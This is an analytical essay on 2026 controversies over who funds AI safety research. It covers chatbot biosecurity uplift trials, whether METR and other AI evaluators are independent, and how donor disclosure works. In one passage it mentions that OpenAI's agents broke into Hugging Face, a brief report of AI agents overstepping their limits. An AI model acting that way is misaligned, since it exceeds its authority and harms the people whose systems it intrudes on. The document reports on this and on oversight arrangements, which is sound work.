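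The trial was much less informative than the researchers had planned, because so few people in either group finished. They calculated that, with a success rate as low as the internet group's, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes no benefit. They chose this model after the trial ended, so a critic could say that they kept analysing until the expected benefit appeared, and they do conclude in their abstract that chatbots brought "a modest performance benefit". But they labelled the analysis as post hoc and reported the null result first. Also, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group got that far.

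The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. Coefficient Giving is not among the named funders. AI companies set up the Forum, and a finding that chatbots don't help novices suits those companies because it weakens the case for restricting their products. Sentinel Bio funds work against pandemics, so it might have had more use for an alarming finding. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but they had no authority over the design.

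Staff from SecureBio and RAND, both Coefficient Giving grantees, helped design and run the trial. Homeland Security Newswire reported that researchers from both organizations later reviewed participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

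The trial therefore shows that the wider network can publish a result that undercuts its own warnings, but it is weak evidence about what happens when Coefficient Giving is the only funder.

#### Different questions, different headlines

Another study that month reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The research division of Scale AI, a company that works with AI developers, produced the study with co-authors from SecureBio and two universities.

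Both findings can be true, because a person can answer a question about cell culture correctly and still fail to keep the cells alive. SecureBio's own virology test had already caused alarm in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on it, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists. A co-author told TIME, in *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that the results made him a "little nervous". Hong and colleagues think such tests may overstate how much chatbots help in a physical laboratory.

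A donor could shape the debate by choosing which studies to fund, without altering any of these results. Lawmakers would see large effects if it funded only computer tests and small ones if it funded only laboratory trials. All three experiments measured help with skills an attacker could use, but none measured how much chatbots help doctors and vaccine makers stop an outbreak, which makes it harder to weigh a model's dangers against its benefits.

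The null results do at least reach policy readers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, sets the Active Site trial beside Zhang's study and calls the evidence from laboratory tasks mixed. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published by Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, acknowledges that warnings of catastrophe "rest on limited evidence". Researchers have also published inconclusive work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot comparing ChatGPT plus the internet with the internet alone, which it describes as too small to give a statistically significant answer.

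Companies can also shape their own tests by choosing the comparison, which lets them report accurate results that favor their products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices using Beam wrote lower-scoring plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus than novices using Kimi K3, a rival model. This result is useful for judging how much danger Beam adds if Kimi K3 is already available, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone.

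#### RAND's warning

RAND has also published the opposite argument. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that existing safety assessments understate the risk because they assume that making a weapon takes hands-on skill that can't be put into words. They point to a Norwegian extremist without formal training who made explosives by following complicated chemical procedures. They also questioned three 2024 models and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

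Brent and McKelvey's examples show that written instructions can sometimes replace training, which the earlier RAND study had not tested. But no novice tried to follow the models' guidance, and nobody compared that guidance with what a novice could find online. The finding that the models "increase" risk therefore rests on Brent and McKelvey's judgement about what the instructions would let someone do. In the Active Site trial, chatbots often gave wrong answers to people who couldn't spot them, which is a reason for caution.

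Brent and McKelvey's published summary lists no funder. They released a first version of the paper on 12 June 2025, so Open Philanthropy's gift that May came too late to pay for much of the work. Earlier gifts could have helped fund it.

| Work | Did it include people without a chatbot? | Main result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | RAND's donors and income; Open Philanthropy probably helped |
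| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | No | Risk has risen | No funder named; RAND published it |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No significant difference on the main measure | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Novices 4.16 times as accurate | Scale AI's research division ran it |
| Reflection, 2026 | No, it compared two models | Its own model helped less | Reflection |

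RAND had many of the same donors when it published a reassuring controlled study in 2024 and an alarming uncontrolled one in 2025. The difference in method explains the different findings better than the funding does. A critic who reads only the 2025 paper, or a defender who reads only the 2024 one, can find support for their view.

### What several agreeing studies are worth

A shared funder matters most when a lawmaker counts how many studies agree. Suppose the lawmaker puts the odds that chatbots seriously help would-be bioterrorists at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. Five studies then report that they do. Each is twice as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false, so each independent study doubles the odds. Five of them give

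(1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or odds of 8 to 1, which is about 89%.

Now suppose that one team did an experiment and the other four papers only cite it. The lawmaker has one piece of evidence, so the odds double once:

(1/4) × 2 = 1/2, or odds of 1 to 2, which is about 33%.

If the experiment was designed so that it would have produced the same alarming answer whether or not chatbots helped, it multiplies the odds by 1, and the lawmaker should still think there is a 20% chance. The 2023 student exercise came close to having this design on the question of whether chatbots beat a search engine.

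Five separate experiments with one donor fall between these cases. Suppose the first doubles the odds, but the donor's preferences make the others less informative, so each multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The odds become

(1/4) × 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.04, which is about 51%.

Together, the studies provide more evidence than one study but much less than five independent ones. The figure of 1.2 is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one for AI research.

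Null results move the odds too, though a small trial moves them less. If chatbots made no difference, a trial like Active Site's would report no significant difference at least 95% of the time. If they truly doubled the odds of success, it would still report none about 64% of the time, because its chance of detecting the effect was only 36%. A lawmaker who started with even odds on a doubling should therefore end at

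0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, and for an effect of that size the figure falls from 50% to about 22%. The trial is decent evidence against a large effect in mid-2025, but it provides much less evidence about a modest effect or about later models. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models, so some of the next evidence may come from a company testing its own product.

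## The 2026 dispute over who pays AI evaluators

A company that tests its own model has a stake in the result, so lawmakers look to outside evaluators. Until 2026, critics of AI safety philanthropy focused more on think tanks and congressional fellows than on evaluators' funding. That changed with Dario Amodei's September essay, which also proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company. He named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems.

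OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Nobody had settled how to fund them. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

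### Kevin Bass's claim

Two days after Amodei's essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (kevinnbass on X, 2026) published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post drew nearly 5 million views within days, and said it had not checked whether the claim was true.

Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, and that the shares had soared. Good Ventures money then supported METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI. In Bass's account, Anthropic's growth lets the foundation pay for more evaluators and alarming articles, and the alarm makes Anthropic's models look powerful and regulation look necessary. Bass concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's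 payroll" and that both METR and Tarbell needed Anthropic to survive.

| Link in the claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna gave Anthropic shares to charity | Documented | Moskovitz confirms it |
| Good Ventures holds the shares | Probable | Moskovitz says "our foundation"; its tax filing doesn't name Anthropic |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Estimated | This is the top of a range |
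| They are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Inferred | They are probably less than half |
| The donor funds Tarbell | Documented | Two grants totalling $3.7 million |
| The donor funds METR | Inferred | METR's list of funders doesn't name it |
| A rising share price pays for more of both | Inferred | Giving has risen, but for several possible reasons |
| METR therefore goes easy on Anthropic | Inferred | METR has criticised Anthropic in public |

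The $7.7 billion comes from two numbers. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, and the company raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion:

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion.

Bass wrote "more than", but the estimate supports only "at most". Forbes's estimate of $500 million in late 2025 could imply a smaller holding. Before the fundraising talks of early 2026, Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion. $500 million is about 0.27% of that, and 0.27% of $965 billion is $2.6 billion. But Forbes may have used the price from early 2025, when the couple moved the shares and Anthropic was worth about $61.5 billion. In that case $500 million is 0.8%, and the two estimates agree. The stake is therefore probably worth between $2.6 billion and $7.7 billion, or somewhat less if Anthropic has since issued many new shares.

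Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing. If that total left out the Anthropic shares, or counted them at an early, low price, even the highest estimate would make them

7.7 / (10.1 + 7.7) ≈ 43% of the portfolio.

Anthropic shares would exceed half of the foundation's assets only if the $10.1 billion already included more than about $2.4 billion of them, or if its other assets have shrunk considerably. So Bass exaggerated, though not wildly. His claim that many of METR's funders would "go under" if Anthropic did was weaker, because Good Ventures would lose a lot of money but still have billions.

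The Tarbell link is well supported. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says that donors have no control over its reporting. It is harder to show that the share price drives the grants. Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity funding has grown enormously since 2024, as Bass's theory predicts, but Coefficient Giving says it is responding to advances in AI, which have also been very large. A foundation also can't easily sell shares in a private company, so a higher estimate of their value doesn't provide cash for grants, although it might make the donor more willing to spend other assets.

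The theory also assumes that the alarm benefits Anthropic. Some of it may, if investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". But some of the groups this donor supports want rules that would delay new models, and a delay would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares.

### Who pays METR

METR says on its website that its main supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; The Pew Charitable Trusts; the Packard Foundation; Schmidt Sciences; and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation group. The European AI Office pays it a small amount for technical help.

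Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the list of METR's donors. The list ends with "many others", so it isn't complete, but it would be strange to leave out a donor of that size. Protos found the two Tarbell grants in Coefficient Giving's archive and mentioned no grants to METR. On the public record, Coefficient Giving does not fund METR directly.

Coefficient Giving's money could have reached METR indirectly through Longview. Coefficient Giving once helped with Longview's running costs, and Longview's pooled funds now support METR. But helping with running costs is different from contributing to the pooled funds, and no public document connects Coefficient Giving's money to the Longview funds that METR lists. In 2022, Open Philanthropy also made a grant to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began as a team testing AI models. That grant may have helped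 METR get started, but it is little evidence of who supports METR now.

METR's first funding on an institutional scale came through The Audacious Project. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and about $17 million of that was for METR. Protos reported that METR announced another $71 million in commitments over the six months before Bass's post. The list of supporters gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total depends on any one donor.

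Bass overlooked a better argument. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. METR lists as donors both Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt and his wife founded. If the two men kept their shares, METR has taken money from at least two sources connected to Anthropic investors, even without counting Good Ventures. This would be a real tie, but a much weaker one than being on a payroll, because METR has many other donors who could replace them.

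#### Money from AI companies and their staff

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but its rule on donations from their employees used to be looser. In *FYI*, a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably from 2025, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. It said it needed the money because understanding how companies trained their models meant hiring people who could otherwise work for those companies, at a time when their pay was "skyrocketing".

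Under its old rule, METR could have received almost half its budget from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it assessed. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, those building the most advanced models. METR has given up a large pool of willing donors, which is some evidence that it takes this conflict of interest seriously.

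METR says it takes no compensation for assessing risks, but it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes. Companies normally charge for them, and long tests of the newest models use huge numbers. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. The tokens don't cover salaries, but if a company withdrew its tokens and access, METR would struggle to test that company's unreleased models.

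#### Staff and advisers

Some personal ties are closer than the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, used to be an unpaid adviser to METR. According to METR's page *Holden Karnofsky*, he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, is on METR's technical staff.

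METR's conflict-of-interest policy deals mostly with ties of this kind. Staff must record the potential conflicts and contributions of everyone working on an assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full record would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It also states in the policy that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

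#### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

METR's published work gives a partial answer. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample and wording. METR added that its own earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up AI research.

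METR published this critical review in the same month that Anthropic raised money at a $965 billion valuation. An evaluator protecting Anthropic's share price would have had good reason to withhold or at least delay it. But one critical review doesn't prove that METR would be equally frank about a danger serious enough to stop a product launch. A fairer test would compare METR's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of OpenAI, Google and Meta, since all four took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

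The money at stake for METR is also small, even on Bass's assumptions. If Good Ventures owns $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and a favorable METR report raises their value by 1%, the foundation gains $77 million. If it gave all of that away within a year and a tenth went to METR, METR would receive $7.7 million. METR had just raised more than nine times that in six months, largely on its reputation for honest testing. A report that delayed a major model could move the share price by much more than 1%, but METR would also lose far more if someone caught it hiding such a finding.

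### Redwood Research

Bass's first few links fit Redwood Research better than METR. Coefficient Giving has given Redwood $36 million, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI brought in both Redwood and METR to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face. So one of the two outside investigators had received grants directly from a donor whose main funders hold Anthropic shares through their foundation.

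However, the company under investigation was OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If the shares influenced Redwood at all, they would have given it a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI. OpenAI invited Redwood anyway, presumably knowing who funded it. METR, which doesn't appear to receive Coefficient Giving's money, worked on the same investigation. That reduces the worry about this donor, though people at both groups share many beliefs about AI risk.

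Coefficient Giving looks for this kind of work to fund. In a call for proposals under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it wrote that governments needed reliable measurements of AI and that it feared current methods weren't "mature enough" to supply them. METR's absence from its grantees is therefore probably not due to a lack of interest in evaluations on Coefficient Giving's part. METR's wish for independent funders may explain it better.

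### What the donors say, and the money still to come

Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Both statements fit the public record, and the first answers the accusation that Moskovitz wanted to get richer.

Neither deals with the foundation's own interest in Anthropic's growth, which its staff and grantees may care about as much as an investor cares about profit. The donors could remove the problem by selling the shares and diversifying, which would be easier after Anthropic lists on the stock market. A listing might also show where the shares are held, because Good Ventures' tax filing names hundreds of public stocks but groups its private holdings into broad categories.

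Anthropic confidentially filed for a public listing in June, Fortune (2026) reported. Berger projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, the equivalent of four or five Gates Foundations, if Anthropic and OpenAI both complete their listings. This total covers every cause that newly rich people might support, so AI safety would receive only part of it.

Much of that money would come from the companies' founders and staff. In an article from January, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Forbes then estimated at about $3.7 billion apiece:

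7 × $3.7 billion × 0.8 ≈ $21 billion.

That estimate seems to be based on a valuation of $183 billion, and Anthropic's valuation has since risen to about five times that. If the founders still own similar fractions of the company, the pledges would now be worth more than $100 billion. Other employees have also committed to donating shares, and Anthropic has said it will match them.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that funding for it will rise and fall with the companies' valuations. This is only partly true for now, since METR has funders without any obvious stake in AI companies and Good Ventures probably still has most of its money elsewhere. The claim could become much more accurate if Anthropic's founders and staff start giving on the scale they have promised.

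METR's rule against donations from AI company employees might not keep that money out. A researcher who has left Anthropic with a fortune in shares seems free to give to METR. A current employee could give to a pooled fund such as Longview's, whose managers could then choose METR without the donor's direction. METR would need to ask its pooled funders where their money came from and decide how large a share from AI company employees was too much. Longview expects to grow very quickly in 2026, so METR may soon face this problem in practice.

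### What a reasonable outsider would think

The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman made a broader and more careful argument than Bass. In his November blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had just published an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. One condition was that AI companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

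Bak-Coleman doubted that the Forum's own members met it. He mapped the connections between AI firms, effective altruist charities and evaluators, and found the same names in several places. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley of Guidelight had worked at OpenAI, Longview and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In Bak-Coleman's summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He acknowledged exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and said that his map wasn't exhaustive, that he had used AI extensively to make it, and that he might have made mistakes.

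He did not claim that anyone had distorted a finding. He argued that independence can't be measured in absolute terms or simply declared, and that it depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. He took this standard from METR's own conflict policy and asked whether METR and the others would meet it.

METR wrote the test for the staff on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman applied it to funders and to a whole community of organisations. That seems fair, since an outsider who worries about an employee's shares would probably worry about a donor's too. But reasonable outsiders can disagree about what the problem is. Someone who fears that evaluators will protect Anthropic will worry about Tallinn's and Moskovitz's shares, while someone who thinks AI risk is overblown will worry about the two donors' beliefs, and wouldn't trust METR any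 more if they sold all their shares.

#### The oil company comparison

Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that the charities and evaluators had names like "Carboniferous Giving" and "Cleaner Futures". Most people would distrust such evaluators, and he asked whether putting a charity between them and the companies would remove the companies' influence.

His example leads readers to picture an oil company paying its own inspectors. METR refuses money from AI companies, and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. A closer parallel would be a software billionaire who bought less than 1% of Shell, gave the shares to a foundation, and used it to support safety inspectors and campaigns for stricter drilling rules. Some people would still object, but many would suspect him of being hostile to oil.

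In a similar case, the Rockefeller family's charities, which grew out of an oil fortune, paid for a Columbia University journalism project that investigated what Exxon had known about climate change. Exxon accused the Rockefellers of conspiring against it, but did not complain that their oil money had made the reporters too gentle. The Rockefeller Family Fund also decided in 2016 to sell its fossil fuel investments, including its Exxon shares, an option also open to Good Ventures.

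The comparison is stronger for access. If Shell could decide which wells the inspectors saw, which workers they spoke to and which findings they published, few people would trust the inspections, no matter who paid for them.

#### Who controls the evaluator's work

AI companies have granted evaluators very different terms.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees work laptops, office space and access to internal systems much like those its own risk assessment teams use. METR can publish its assessments without the company's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can publicly describe any removals and say whether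 it thinks they were justified. But METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise.

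| Evaluator | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| METR | Assesses misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

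None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but a possible sale of that size would be a much more direct conflict of interest than anything Bass found at METR.

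The same evaluator has broad access at Anthropic and a narrow task at OpenAI. Its donors are the same in both places, so the difference comes from the companies. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers the month before, and two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. If employees think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less, however independent its funding is.

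The Forum's members also have an interest in these terms. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the evaluators that OpenAI signed. An open letter asking companies to rely on independent evaluators is partly a request that they use the members' services on better terms. But the members probably also understand better than anyone which restrictions hinder their work.

Bak-Coleman pointed out that the embedded evaluator model borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work full-time at power plants. Anthropic made a similar comparison with the inspectors regulators place in large banks. Both examples complicate the argument over who pays evaluators. The nuclear industry does pay for its inspectors, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from fees, mostly paid by the companies it regulates. But plant owners can't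 choose the inspectors, narrow their task or stop paying when they dislike a report.

A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support for AI assessments unpredictable and too small. It suggested that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which their Frontier Model Forum would start. Pooling the money would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator over one report. The companies could still reduce their payments or leave the fund, which a nuclear plant owner can't do without giving up its licence.

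## Does disclosing the funding solve the problem?

Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, so defenders argue that anyone who distrusts a study can look up who paid for it and allow for that. Suppose a senator's aide reads a think tank's paper on AI risk that cites an experiment. The aide has to discover that one donor funds both the think tank and the experimenters, then decide how much less weight to give their agreement. The aide can usually find the donor in public records, though seldom quickly. The second step is harder, because researchers disagree about whether disclosure improves people's judgement at all.

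### The donor's own records

Coefficient Giving lists the "vast majority" of its grants in public databases, usually within a few months, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It leaves out a few because publicity could endanger grantees, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political settings. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, said that publicity for work on contentious political issues "could help their opponents prepare to counter them". Some AI advocacy would fit that description. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving has left out any such grants, but outsiders can't check.

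Two changes have made the records less useful for tracing the funding behind citations. In 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from older pages. When 1a3orn traced the biology citations that year, his list included $77,000 for an individual who had written an overview. Someone repeating the exercise today might not be able to match a personal grant to its recipient. In mid-2025, the donor also stopped writing a summary page for most grants. Its AI and biosecurity funding is on track to nearly triple in 2026, so it may give its largest sums with the least public explanation.

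The money can also arrive under another name. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants to be made by Good Ventures, by its own Action Fund or from its donor-advised funds at two large charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. With a donor-advised fund, the donor recommends a recipient and the charity legally makes the gift.

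MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, deals with this by listing both the original donor and the charity that passed the money on. MATS's *Financial Transparency* gives the date and size of each donation. In 2025, MATS received about $20.9 million in cash, including $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving through the National Philanthropic Trust, $3.6 million from Coefficient Giving through the Silicon Valley foundation and $4.6 million from Good Ventures:

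(11.8 + 3.6 + 4.6) / 20.9 ≈ 96%.

An aide who saw only the legal givers would connect Good Ventures with about 22% of the money. Most of the rest would appear to come from two charities that handle gifts for many donors. The Silicon Valley foundation also passed on $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so money from two separate AI safety donors would be listed under its name.

American tax rules add to the confusion. Many charities have to show that they have broad public support rather than a few rich donors. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that gifts from its accounts at the two charities count as public support, while gifts from Good Ventures don't. About three-quarters of MATS's cash income for 2025 therefore qualifies as public support, even though one grantmaker chose where it went.

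MATS also lists free computing from AI companies, including OpenAI services that it values at $120,000. This support wouldn't appear in Coefficient Giving's database. For groups that don't publish such a page, the aide could check tax returns, but Candid's *Grants data fact sheet* says that grant data can take six months to two years after filing to reach its database, and a bill could pass in that time.

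### What four documents reveal

Four documents that an aide might read show how much the effort varies. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't establish which kind of disclosure is most common.

| Document | What it discloses | What the aide must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Montague's 2023 paper on biotechnology threats | Open Philanthropy's grants | Who funded the work he disagrees with |
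| RAND's 2024 chatbot experiment | "Gifts from RAND supporters" and RAND's own income | RAND's list of donors, which doesn't match gifts to studies |
| The Active Site laboratory trial, 2026 | Three funders, none of them Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving's support for SecureBio and RAND, whose staff helped |
| Transformer's April 2026 article on Public First Action | Nothing about Transformer's own donors | Transformer's ethics page |

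Even an excellent funding note covers only the paper in which it appears. When Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues cited the student exercise on chatbots and pandemics in 2023, an aide would have had to look up GovAI and SecureBio separately to learn that Open Philanthropy had funded both. 1a3orn could make that connection because Open Philanthropy published its grants, but it took a determined volunteer, and even he seems to have missed Montague's grants.

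Coefficient Giving could make this easier by requiring grantees to name it in their papers. Instead, it tells them to follow the customs of their field and adds that "if you would rather leave it out, that's fine too". It says it doesn't want special recognition, which may be true, but an acknowledgement also helps readers. The customs of machine learning are a poor guide, since its conference papers hardly ever include a conflict-of-interest statement.

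Transformer has a clearer rule. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, it identifies Coefficient Giving as its main funder and promises to disclose the relationship in any story that reports on a funder or includes an interview with a funder's employee. Its staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. The April article was about Public First Action's donors, so the disclosure rule didn't require a note. Readers might still have wanted to know that the largest AI safety donor was paying most of the costs of a publication criticising secrecy in AI safety politics.

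### What the conflict policy covers

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team may then inform others who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and the organisation discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

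These are sensible rules, but the disclosures go to colleagues, so an aide who looks up a grant can't learn whether anyone had a conflict or stepped aside. Alexander Berger went further than the policy requires by publicly mentioning that his wife worked at MATS. An older Open Philanthropy summary of the policy used the similar example of a staff member whose spouse was an executive at a grantee.

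The policy is also about private interests, such as a friendship or a personal investment. It has no rule for Good Ventures' Anthropic shares, or for cases where the donor pays for both a study and a campaign that uses it. Either situation could arise without any staff member gaining personally. METR's policy could cover more of these situations because its test is whether a reasonable outsider would lose trust in an assessment.

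### Advocates with unnamed donors

A public database helps less when an advocacy group can keep its donors secret. WKMS's *As he eyes presidential run, Beshear’s dark money group reports $892K haul* (2026) gives an example from outside AI. Heckbent, a 501(c)(4) formed by allies of Kentucky's governor, wrote "N/A" beside each of its 38 contributions in its tax return for 2025. Reporters identified a few of its donors from those donors' own records, including the gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety, which reported giving it $100,000.

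The same method would work better for foundations, which have to list their grants, than for rich individuals, whose tax returns are private. An aide is therefore more likely to find a gift from Good Ventures than one from an AI company's employee.

The clearest AI case is Public First Action, which is also a 501(c)(4). In April 2026, Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that Anthropic had barred the group from using its $20 million gift to influence federal elections. Neither organisation had disclosed this restriction, although several news outlets, including Transformer, had assumed the money would help pay for election campaigns. Anthropic explained the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors.

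A week later, Transformer used the restriction to infer that unnamed donors had given Public First Action at least $5.5 million. The group had sent at least that much to three super PACs, and its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose money couldn't go to elections. The group declined to name the other donors.

Six people had given to the super PACs directly, which made their names public. They included two Anthropic researchers and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) to keep some donors anonymous "seems pretty standard". He was right about American politics, where nonprofits with secret donors had put an estimated $1.4 billion into the midterms (Popular Information, *$1.4 billion in dark money*, 2026). But Public First Action listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, so critics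 could fairly complain about its anonymous donors.

Its main opponent, Leading the Future, named all the donors to its super PAC. Leading the Future also funded Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that, according to Transformer, almost certainly had undisclosed donors of its own, but this wasn't its main election vehicle. So in April, an aide could learn more about who was paying for election ads against strict AI rules than about who was paying for ads on the other side.

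Anthropic's restriction may also have done less to separate its money from elections than it seems. A 501(c)(4) can't make elections its main activity, which usually means keeping election spending below half of its total spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $20 million on public education, the usual rule would let it spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on elections. Transformer thought the real limit might be much lower.

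In June, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that this side had received "millions more" from donors who still weren't public. Some other gifts to the network were public, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). No public record shows that Coefficient Giving supplied any of the money from undisclosed donors. The lack of a record can't completely rule out a gift, because its Action Fund can give to 501(c)(4) groups and its databases may leave out politically sensitive grants.

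### Company ties that readers didn't see

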